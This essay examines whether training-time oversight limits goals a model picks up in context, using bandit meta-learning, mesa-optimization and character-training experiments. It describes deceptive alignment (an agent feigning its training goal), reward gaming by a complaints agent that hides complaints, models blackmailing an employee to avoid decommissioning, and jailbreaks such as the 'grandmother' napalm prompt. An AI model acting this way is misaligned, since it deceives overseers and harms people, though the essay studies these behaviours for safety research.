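# Can training-time oversight constrain goals that a model pursues only in context?

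## Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token, or small piece, at a time. When developers connect it to tools that let it run code or send messages, it becomes an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. Developers do much of the work of controlling the model before anyone uses it, by training it, watching the training for signs of trouble, and testing the result. Afterwards, people give the model goals that its developers never saw, and it can get better at reaching them as it works, without further training. AI safety researchers disagree about how far the developers' earlier work limits the goals a model will pursue during use. Their disagreement rests on the distinction between learning in the network's weights and learning in its context.

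### Weights and context

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets them by gradient descent. Each step runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. After many such steps on a large amount of text, the network predicts text well. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the network acts and receives a numerical reward instead of a correct answer to copy, and the update makes well-rewarded actions more probable.

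Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples or rewards. Developers use part of it, called alignment training, to make the model behave as they intend, for instance to follow instructions and refuse to help with crimes. Training-time oversight consists of fine-tuning, monitoring the training, and evaluating the model before release.

The context is all the input the model has at a given moment: instructions, examples, its own earlier output, the results of its tools and any feedback. A run is one continuous stretch of work in one context, starting with the instruction. During a run, the context grows with every step while the weights do not change.

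Even so, a model can get better at a task by using material in its context, with its weights unchanged. This is in-context learning. For example, if a prompt defines ten invented words, a capable model can use them correctly even though it never saw them in training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could improve from scores alone. They gave it a task, scored its answer with a number, and repeated the task with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt, without explaining what was wrong with any answer. In one task, the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Answers improved over repeated attempts, and performance dropped when the researchers left out the scores or kept the context short. In-context learning that raises a score or brings some outcome closer over the course of a run is in-context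 optimization.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network when a model learns in context. Some think the network carries out something like gradient descent in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while handling an input. Others think it mostly recognizes a task it already knows.

### The two-armed bandit

The clearest demonstrations come from older work on meta-learning, which used models much smaller than language models. Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly by itself.

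The standard task is the bandit, named after the slot machine. A machine has two levers. Each pays 1 with a fixed probability, which the player does not know, and 0 otherwise. Trying both levers for too long wastes pulls on the worse one, but committing too early risks choosing the worse one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on this game. Such a network carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Before every pull, the network received the last lever it had pulled, the resulting payoff and the number of the current pull. It then output a probability of pulling each lever. After 100 pulls, the researchers reset the hidden state and introduced a new machine, with each lever's chance of paying out drawn independently between 0 and 1. Across 20,000 machines, reinforcement learning adjusted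 the weights to increase total payoffs. The researchers then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new machines.

Suppose one of these new machines pays out with probability 0.3 on the left lever and 0.7 on the right. The following eight pulls are invented to show how a good player might begin. The last two columns give the best estimate of each lever's probability, (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), for a player who starts with no idea what it is.

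| Pull | Lever | Payoff | Estimate, left | Estimate, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | right | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | left | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The sixth pull is exploration. The player tries the left lever again, although the right looks better, because the left has had only two tries and one more risks little. After the eighth pull the player stays with the right lever almost all the time. On a machine with the two chances swapped, the same player would see different payoffs and end up on the left. A frozen network that plays well must also end up on different levers on the two machines, even though its weights are identical on both. Only the history differs, and the network holds it in its hidden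 state until the next reset.

Wang and colleagues scored play by regret, the expected payoff lost by pulling the worse lever. Here each left pull adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret, so the three in the table add 1.2. Random play over 100 pulls would add about 20. The frozen network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, and higher regret than the Gittins index, the theoretical optimum in the comparison. These results average the five best of 100 training configurations, so they show what such training can produce rather than what it usually produces. A network trained without the payoff as an input played at chance level.

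In the same year, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, got similar results with more levers. With five levers and 100 pulls, their network collected an average total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. On the hardest version, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same kind of network closed the gap when trained to imitate Gittins play, so the weakness lay in the reinforcement learning rather than the network's capacity. They describe a slow algorithm that writes a fast one into the weights, and the fast one stores what it has learned about the current machine in the activations.

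The slow algorithm shapes the fast one. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on machines whose two chances always added up to 1, so that every pull of one lever gave information about the other. These networks beat the network trained on independent levers when the new machine had the same structure. On machines with independent levers they did worse, evidently because they still relied on the missing link. But networks trained only on machines with chances of 0.1 and 0.9 also played well when the chances could take any values that added up to 1. So the training did constrain later learning, but a developer who looked only at scores on the training machines would have had trouble predicting how.

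Current language models work from the text of the context each time they produce a token, rather than carrying a hidden state forward in this way. The difference matters little here, since in both cases the weights stay fixed and any adaptation comes from the history.

### Where the goal is

The bandit network learns in context which lever to pull, but its goal of collecting payoffs comes from training. A network trained to collect zeros would have chosen the levers that most often give zeros on the same machines.

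*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary that most of the later debate uses. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the goal it pursues is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, so programmers don't choose it the way they choose the training objective.

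Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that seeks doors earns exactly the same reward as one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training has ended, the agent's output depends only on the mesa-objective.

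Under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, a trained model that gets good results is a mesa-optimizer only if it gets them by searching. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A bandit network could also play well without searching, by keeping two tallies and applying a fixed rule to them, so the bandit results do not by themselves establish that the network is a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Hubinger and colleagues do, however, cite the work of Duan's group as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. A looser definition, which is more useful for language models, covers any trained model that carries out optimization when it is used.

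The red-seeking agent's goal is in its weights, so it heads for red in any maze. A language model can be instructed to "reach the door" and, an hour later, to "touch nothing but the furniture", and it can pursue each goal in turn without any change to its weights. The weights hold a procedure for reading a goal off the context and pursuing it, and the goal itself is in the prompt. The goal was also in the prompt in the experiments of Song and colleagues. Their prompts labelled the score as a reward and instructed the model either to try something new or to build on its best-scoring answers, so the model was given written instructions to raise the score.

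Goals that a model picks up in context make the job of oversight harder to describe, because even a developer who could read the weights perfectly would not find those goals there in advance. This is one reason some researchers argue that training sets only a starting point. But training also shapes how the model reads its context, including which instructions it acts on, which it refuses, and what it does when an instruction leaves something out. Such a model arguably has a mesa-objective in its weights, roughly "do what the context asks, within these bounds". Whether training-time oversight can constrain the model's later goals then depends largely on whether the bounds apply to goals that were absent when the model learned those bounds.

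### The question stated formally

Let θ stand for the weights at the end of training and g for a goal in the instruction. After t steps of a run the model has before it the history

hₜ = (g, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where each a is an action (a token, a command, the pull of a lever) and each o is what came back. The model is a policy π, a fixed rule that gives the probabilities of the next action for any history:

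aₜ₊₁ ~ π(hₜ; θ).

Song and colleagues use similar notation to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates θ as experience comes in. In-context reinforcement learning leaves θ fixed, so any improvement within the run has to come through hₜ.

Developers act on θ by rewarding, correcting or inspecting what the model does on a finite collection of histories h⁽¹⁾, …, h⁽ⁿ⁾. The question is what good behaviour on those n histories implies about the model's behaviour on the histories that arise in use, where g is new and the feedback comes from an environment that no developer built.

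Training can generalize to new histories even when n is tiny compared with the number of possible histories. Each pull of a two-armed bandit has four possible outcomes (two levers times two payoffs), so before its hundredth pull the network might face any of 4⁹⁹ histories, about 4 × 10⁵⁹. It trained on 20,000 machines with 100 pulls each, so it saw at most two million decisions, yet it played well on new machines. This was possible because the order of past payoffs does not matter in this game, only how often each lever was pulled and how often it paid. Only 171,700 such tallies can precede the hundredth pull, so two million decisions can come close to covering the differences that matter.

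Nobody has a comparable list for goals in ordinary language. If an instruction differs by one word from those in training, a developer cannot easily predict whether the model will treat it the same way. Even a large training sample can leave an assumption untested. The networks that had only played machines with linked levers had just as large a sample, but it contained no case that would have exposed their assumption that the levers were linked.

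### How long the runs are

In 2026 these histories can be long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long evaluators estimate the task takes a human expert. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models had by then reached a time horizon of about one human working week, which was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

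Those hours measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Agents often need far less time, and most of their runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these runs lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, although the experienced users also interrupted it more often.

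Delegation goes further inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), its agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

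Each intervention adds a person's judgment to the history hₜ. When nobody intervenes, hₜ fills with the model's own output and tool results, and developers are least able to write out these histories in advance.

### What "constrain" could mean

The claim that training constrains the goals a model pursues can mean that training makes some goal impossible to pursue, makes the model unlikely to pursue it, or lets developers detect beforehand that the model would pursue it. Evidence for one of these can provide no support for another.

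A goal is impossible for a model if the model can make no progress on it, whatever the context contains. For example, the bandit network that never received its payoffs could not find the better lever on any machine. Developers aim at something similar for language models when they leave dangerous material out of the training data or fine-tune a model to erase an ability. Ordinary fine-tuning does not make a goal impossible, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, and training can push a probability very low without bringing it to zero. A model that learns in context may also pick up from a manual an ability that its developers kept out of the weights.

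Alignment training mostly aims to make a model unlikely to pursue such goals. It changes the model's prior, which is the probability of a pattern of behaviour before the context gives any evidence for it. A low prior helps, but even a rare behaviour can become likely to appear over many runs. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 independent runs. The probability can also change during a run. Just as the probability of choosing the right lever on the ninth pull depends on the eight payoffs before it, the probability of a behaviour measured at the start of a context may not hold after several hours of feedback.

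Evaluations before release are meant to detect unwanted behaviour. For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before OpenAI released it (*november 2025 progress report*, 2025). Such tests don't change the weights, so they constrain the model only if people respond to the results, for instance by holding back the release, adding safeguards or training the model again. Monitoring during training is also meant to detect unwanted behaviour, and when developers train against what they find, it is meant to make that behaviour unlikely too.

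If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, a developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000, provided that the runs in use resemble the test runs. That condition is in doubt for a goal that first appears after release.

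## The case that training sets the limits

A goal that developers didn't anticipate can still resemble goals the model saw in training. Some researchers expect good training to settle in advance how a model will interpret an unfamiliar instruction and what means it will use to carry it out. No single work argues the whole case, so this section combines arguments from several.

1. The trained weights compute everything a model does in a context, including how it reads a stated goal and what it counts as progress. Training has therefore already shaped the map from goals to conduct.
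2. A model that adapts during a run is responding to what it observes, as any good policy must. Nobody needs to suppose that it contains a second learner with a goal of its own.
3. The optimizers that researchers have found inside small models fit predictions to data. They do not plan to change the world, so they are weak evidence for dangerous goals.
4. Developers can rehearse the situation in which a model receives a goal, and they can train traits that hold whatever the goal is.

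If claims 1 to 3 are right, a model's goals come from its training and its instructions. If claim 4 is also right, developers can control what training contributes.

### What the weights fix in advance

In the notation π(hₜ; θ), a new goal enters through the history hₜ, and the weights θ determine what effect it has. Research on meta-learning makes this more exact. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal reasoners on prediction and bandit tasks. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each task it might be facing, revises those probabilities as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected return. On a bandit, the revised probability of a task τ is

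P(τ | hₜ) ∝ p(τ) × P(o₁ | a₁, τ) × … × P(oₜ | aₜ, τ),

where p(τ) is how often τ came up in training. The networks behaved like such agents, and the two had similar enough internal structure that one could approximately simulate the other.

On this account, the context can only reweight possibilities that training already supplied. Suppose a player's first pull on a new machine is the left lever, and it pays out. A player who learned on independent levers still puts the right lever's chance of paying out at 0.50, while one who learned on levers whose chances add up to 1 puts it at 0.33.

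Language models show something similar, though less exactly. Researchers at Anthropic tested a method called model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the intended reasons for a behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. They taught models different reasons, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of cheese preferences. When asked about art, literature and transport, each model tended to express the values it had learned as the reason for its taste in cheese.

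Claim 1 is hard to dispute, but it does little for oversight by itself because it is equally true of a model that blackmails its operator. That model's trained weights also compute everything it does. Training produces the mapping from goals to conduct, but that doesn't mean anyone has checked it. In the cheese experiment, a developer who looked only at the fine-tuning examples could not have predicted what either model would say about art.

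*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) identifies a related weakness. Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain things were, so ordinary meta-training gives an agent no reason to be more careful when a situation is unfamiliar. The defenders' best reply comes from the same paper, where changing the meta-training made agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. Training can apparently also shape how agents behave in unfamiliar situations, if developers think to train for it.

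### Shah's reply

The 2020 post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, on the AI safety research forum Alignment Forum, described later work by Wang's group at DeepMind. It reported that the researchers had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning and were surprised to find a second learning algorithm running inside it. The post's author took this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and was alarmed.

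Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". The best policy for a bandit has to track past rewards and base later choices on them, and reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one. Shah argued that people should therefore have expected a network that explores first and then exploits, and that seeing one should not change their estimate of how likely mesa-optimization is. Shah added that the paper provided roughly no evidence for an internal search algorithm, because a network can play well without searching.

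Another commenter on the post argued that the inner procedure had survived training only because it served the training goal, so its own goal would probably still be a recognizable special case of the training goal even after circumstances changed.

Shah's argument concerns what to infer from one kind of evidence. He accepted that such a network can reasonably be described as containing a separate learning algorithm, and that any intelligent system produced by deep reinforcement learning would have to learn during use. The post's author then raised the question of search, citing an experiment which suggested that a network of this type had learned a model of its task and was planning ahead. Shah answered that if "search" covers anything that learns quickly, then every generally intelligent trained policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so finding one would not be new information.

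Shah still worried that a system's capabilities might generalize to a new situation while its objective did not. The agent that learned to seek red things in a maze of red doors fails this way when the doors are blue, even without a second learner inside it. Claim 2 does not address that danger. The commenter's point about special cases also has a gap. It relied on feedback gradually reconfiguring the inner procedure when circumstances changed, "assuming the RNN's weights hadn't been frozen", but the weights are frozen in the runs at issue here.

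A defender can accept all this and still think the argument is useful. If there is no hidden second agent, the remaining problem is a failure to generalize, and broader and better training is a familiar remedy for that.

### Optimizing predictions and optimizing outcomes

Researchers have, however, looked inside some small networks and found something that does resemble an optimizer. The best-known case is *Transformers learn in context by gradient descent*. Transformers are the kind of network behind current language models, and self-attention is the operation by which they combine information from different places in the context. In the simplest version of the task, the context contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a new x, and the network must predict the matching y. One way to do this is to fit a line through the origin, y = Wx, by reducing the squared error

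L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent from W = 0, with step size η, gives W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). A simplified self-attention layer can compute exactly this sum by multiplying the new x by each xᵢ and adding up the yᵢ weighted by those products. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, W is 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. When the researchers trained small transformers on regression tasks of this kind, the networks closely resembled models learned by gradient descent, and in some cases their weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand.

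This network optimizes predictions. The yᵢ are already in the context, and nothing the network outputs will change them. An agent that optimizes outcomes does something different. It chooses its next action aₜ₊₁ to make

E[R | hₜ, aₜ₊₁]

large, where R is some later result that depends on what the action does to the world. Such an agent can have a reason to acquire resources, or to stop people from interfering, because these things can raise R. A network that fits a line has no such reason. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant made the same point by observing that these networks are not consequentialists, meaning systems that choose outputs for their effects.

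A further objection, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is that the layer performs gradient descent only on squared error. Because that measure of error can't be changed, the layer cannot explain how a language model adopts an objective from its prompt. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises the same difficulty for GPT models, asking how the network would determine from an ordinary-language prompt what it should minimize.

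These points address one piece of evidence well, but claim 3 is much weaker for a model that acts. The bandit networks already chose levers for the payoffs that followed. An agent that edits code changes the test results it will read next, so its observations depend on its actions, unlike the yᵢ. The participant who called the small transformers non-consequentialist also predicted that someone would find consequentialist optimizers in Decision Transformers, which generate actions rather than predictions. This participant thought the regression result had already refuted the reassuring argument that an internal optimizer is too inefficient for training to produce.

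Defenders can reply that an outcome-optimizing model must get its target from somewhere. The bandit network pursued payoffs because training rewarded payoffs, and a coding agent pursues passing tests because someone asked for them. If that is generally true, agents make it more important to train a model to handle goals well, but they are not evidence that training fails to constrain those goals. The case then depends mostly on claim 4.

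### Training for goals nobody has listed

Developers cannot list the goals that users will bring, but they can train a model on many situations in which it receives a goal, and aim the training at traits such as honesty, which apply to any task. This is called character training. The fullest published rationale for it is the document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. *Claude’s new constitution* says that Anthropic moved away from an earlier list of standalone principles because it believes a model has to understand why its developers want a behaviour to use good judgment in novel situations.

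Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, argue that good judgment combined with a few well-understood rules tends to generalize better than unexplained constraints. Their example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow it even when it didn't help the person, Claude might generalize the lesson and come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They want Claude's character to stay stable across tasks. They also expect merely imposed values to be brittle, so a model under pressure may rationalize them away.

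The best evidence that this can work comes from the same company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal from its prompt and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

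| Extra fine-tuning | Size, in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Very similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Very similar scenarios, model also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most here because the training conversations gave the user a goal and a tempting way to reach it, while the model only gave advice. The training still changed what the model did when it had a goal and tools of its own. The bounds held for goals that were absent when the model learned those bounds, and the view depends on this kind of transfer. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the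 rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Experiments on models other than Claude support the same conclusion. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained 11 personas into three openly available models. These personas were more robust than those produced by prompting or by activation steering, which alters a network's activations while it runs. So a persona trained into the weights seems to be more robust than one that exists only in the context.

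The Anthropic results also show how claim 4 can fail. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models was chat without tools. This kind of training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the test scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the trained character depended partly on a cue in the context. A later model, Sonnet 4.5, was trained on scenarios close to the test and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

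Blackmail is also easy to recognize as wrong. A model that spends hours improving a flawed score may never face such a clear choice. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that their intentions for Claude may not be realized, which is partly why they ask it to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning.

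Defenders answer that developers traced the Claude 4 failure to a gap in training and largely closed it. Some who worry about learning after release share part of this confidence. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series by Subramani, Arike and their co-authors, examines what happens when agents keep what they learn from one session to the next. One post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve until even substantial fine-tuning cannot easily override a model's character. A character that withstood changes to the weights would plausibly withstand a long context too. But the improvement in character training is a forecast, and the same post warns that several environments where agents learn on the job could plausibly reward misaligned behaviour.

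### What the view predicts

If training sets the limits, changing a model's alignment training should alter its conduct across many goals that the new training never mentioned, and changing the length of a run should alter it much less. Failures in use should come from gaps in what the model practised, as the Claude 4 failure apparently did, and closing a gap should also help with goals that the repair didn't include. The clearest disagreement with the other views is over whether conduct changes during a long run. On this view, a model working on unfamiliar goals should cut corners about as often in the tenth hour as in the first few minutes, even after thousands of steps of feedback from an environment that the developer never saw. Those who think training sets only a starting point expect the rate to drift.

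## The case that training sets only a starting point

One can expect a model's conduct to drift during a long run and still think its developers trained it well. On this view, training produces a procedure that reads a goal from the context and gets better at reaching it. Many different procedures would behave well in training, and their differences may appear only with a goal or a history that training left out. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019 about objectives held in the weights, so it needs some adapting before it applies to goals in a prompt.

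### Why training might produce an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining policies, and good performance on a hard task requires some minimum number of bits. Training can do all of this optimization in advance by tuning the network's response to each situation, or it can produce a network that does part of the optimization itself when it encounters the situation.

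Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can apply x bits of its own to any situation costs f(x) bits. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning, spread evenly over the N kinds. Each situation then receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

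Adding more kinds of situation dilutes the tuning but not the network's own optimization. For example, when P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x for 2 kinds of situation is 1, and tuning supplies 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With 10 kinds, the best x is 5, and tuning supplies 7.5 of 12.5 bits. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, and the network supplies all 10 bits itself, whereas tuning alone would have supplied 5.

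Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model. Real situations overlap, so tuning for one often helps with another. Hubinger's group also describes a pressure towards compact solutions. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so training that favours short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Limits on computing time favour ready-made responses instead. A network that can save intermediate results partly escapes those limits, and a language model does something like this when it writes out its reasoning and reads it back.

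Language models train on extremely varied text and tasks, so if the argument is sound, it should apply fairly strongly to them. But Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and supported it with theory rather than experiments.

### Different objectives with the same score

Training selects weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores, so it cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same actions, such as seeking doors and seeking red things when every door is red.

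In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards a lit lamp. An agent that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will both press as often as they can, so they get equal scores. Yet the delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, since it arrives only when the lamp lights. So the training data can contain the information needed to identify the right objective without training using it.

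Sometimes an agent with a wrong objective behaves well because it lacks the option to do otherwise. A robot whose objective is to sweep a dusty floor as often as possible will clean well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. In other cases, the agent may know only a simple, harmless strategy until it has run long enough to think of a complicated, harmful one. Its behaviour would then change partway through a run, even though its weights and objective stayed the same.

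An agent that understood its training could also behave well to protect its objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent is trained to reach corner A but wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, and its weights are updated only after the first two. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it gets there only once, whereas if it goes to A twice and then to B, it gets there three times. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also warn that future systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively. But deceptive alignment requires an objective that lasts from one episode to the next. A goal that first appears in a user's prompt did not exist during training, so the model cannot have behaved well then in order to protect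 it.

### Goals that arrive in the context

Hubinger and colleagues come closest to describing language models when they discuss a network whose objective "points to" information it gathers while running. Such a network might have a shorter description than one with its whole objective built in, because the environment supplies part of the content. They meant a network whose objective points to the training objective. The objective of a language model that follows instructions similarly points to something in the context, and training has to determine what that is.

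Adapted to such models, the argument runs as follows.

1. On some tasks a model can do well only by learning during the run, so training on those tasks selects for a learning procedure.
2. A procedure that works on many tasks takes its goal from the context, and it accepts goals that never came up in training.
3. Training covers few of the possible goals, and few of the situations in which each could arise.
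4. Many procedures behave alike everywhere that training covers and differently elsewhere, and the training score gives no reason to prefer one of them.
5. Good behaviour in training therefore leaves open what the model will pursue when it meets a new goal, or a familiar goal in a new situation.

A model needs to learn during the run because a weight update can use the result of an action only after the model has acted. A bandit player with 100 pulls on a new machine, for example, cannot wait for an update that comes after the hundredth. Some algorithms update the weights after every step, which weakens the argument for the training period, but after deployment the weights do not change at all. Shah accepted this part of the argument, which does not require the model to be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

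Language models plainly do accept goals in words, including many that nobody trained them on. The dispute is mostly over the fourth step.

### One instruction, two readings

Imagine an agent that handles complaints for a shop and is instructed to bring the number of open complaints down to zero. This could mean that it should settle each customer's problem, or that it should make the counter show zero. During training, the agent has one useful command, "answer", which settles a complaint and so closes it. After release, the shop installs software with a second command, "close", which quickly takes a complaint off the list without settling it. Suppose an agent with either reading takes the quickest route to its goal.

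| Setting | Commands | Agent that settles problems | Agent that lowers the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 3 complaints | answer | answer, answer, answer | answer, answer, answer |
| Use, 3 complaints | answer, close | answer, answer, answer | close, close, close |

In training both agents produce the history

(g, answer, 2 open, answer, 1 open, answer, 0 open)

and earn the same reward. Let A be the hypothesis that the agent settles problems, B the hypothesis that it lowers the count, and D the whole training record. For a developer who wants to know which agent training has produced,

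P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The two agents were equally likely to produce D, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds after training therefore equal the odds before it, and a million more complaints of the same kind would not change them. An evaluation before release would not change them either, unless it included something like the "close" command. A developer who could read the agent's reasoning might be able to tell which agent it is, since the two could reach the same actions by different thoughts.

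Before this training begins, the intended reading may already be much more likely than the alternative, because a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which hiding complaints counts as cheating. The example shows only that the rewards in this training don't make the intended reading any more likely relative to the alternative.

Rewording can clarify a single instruction, but the goal of following instructions in general is also ambiguous. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, reproduces a list by Jeremy Gillen of goals that a model might acquire from training to follow instructions. For instance, the model might aim for the writer of an instruction to believe, on seeing its behaviour, that it had followed the instruction. A model with this goal would do honest work wherever the writer could check it. Another possible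 goal is for the writer to feel positively towards the model. Each goal on the list is implausible by itself, but together they illustrate how many aspects of the model's goal the training data leave open.

The complaints agent goes wrong the first time it can use "close", perhaps in its first minute. Ambiguity alone is therefore no reason to expect the agent to behave worse in the tenth hour of a run. Its behavior would get worse only if something changed during the run.

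### How a context could undo alignment training

Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer than in training departs from the training conditions in a way that developers would find hard to eliminate. But the unfamiliar history that results need not make the system behave worse.

Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that alignment training is insufficient because of the same ability that makes language models useful, which is learning a task from context. On this account, in-context learning works like temporary fine-tuning. The model builds an internal objective from the examples or instructions in its context and gets better at meeting it. If fine-tuning can undo alignment training, then a prompt should be able to do so too.

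Millière cites evidence that both fine-tuning and prompting can overcome safety training. Researchers fine-tuned a model on only 100 question-and-answer pairs designed to subvert its safety training, and it then broke the safety rules on more than 99% of held-out test questions. Others put a few demonstrations of harmful answers in a prompt, without changing the model's weights, and the model then answered new harmful requests. A longer context leaves room for more demonstrations, and Millière holds that better alignment training only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs.

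Conflicts between the aims of alignment training make the attacks easier. In one attack, a user asked ChatGPT to play a beloved late grandmother who used to recite napalm instructions at bedtime. The model's training to be helpful and comforting worked against its training to withhold dangerous information, and it gave the instructions. Developers could make a model less responsive to its context, but that would also make it less useful for ordinary work.

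Millière relies partly on research suggesting that networks carry out gradient descent in their activations, and concedes that results from toy models may not transfer to real ones. But the argument doesn't depend on that mechanism, because a model that can learn an unfamiliar task from a prompt can presumably learn a harmful one too.

The larger weakness of Millière's evidence is that somebody wrote these prompts to produce harm. Millière notes that attackers can also plant instructions in web pages that an agent will read. But most of what an agent reads over a long day's work, such as error messages, neither instructs it to cause harm nor demonstrates misconduct. The evidence therefore shows that context can override alignment training, but gives little indication of how often ordinary feedback would.

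### Revising goals by reasoning about them

The model can also produce the disruptive material itself. Herd imagines an agent that begins well behaved, with no hidden optimizer in its weights. It is evaluating a product and has just finished sorting the reviews. To decide what to do next, it asks why it was sorting them and returns to the larger task. Any agent on a long job needs to ask what its subgoals are for. But it has no obvious reason to stop asking when it reaches the user's request, and it may go on to ask why it follows such requests.

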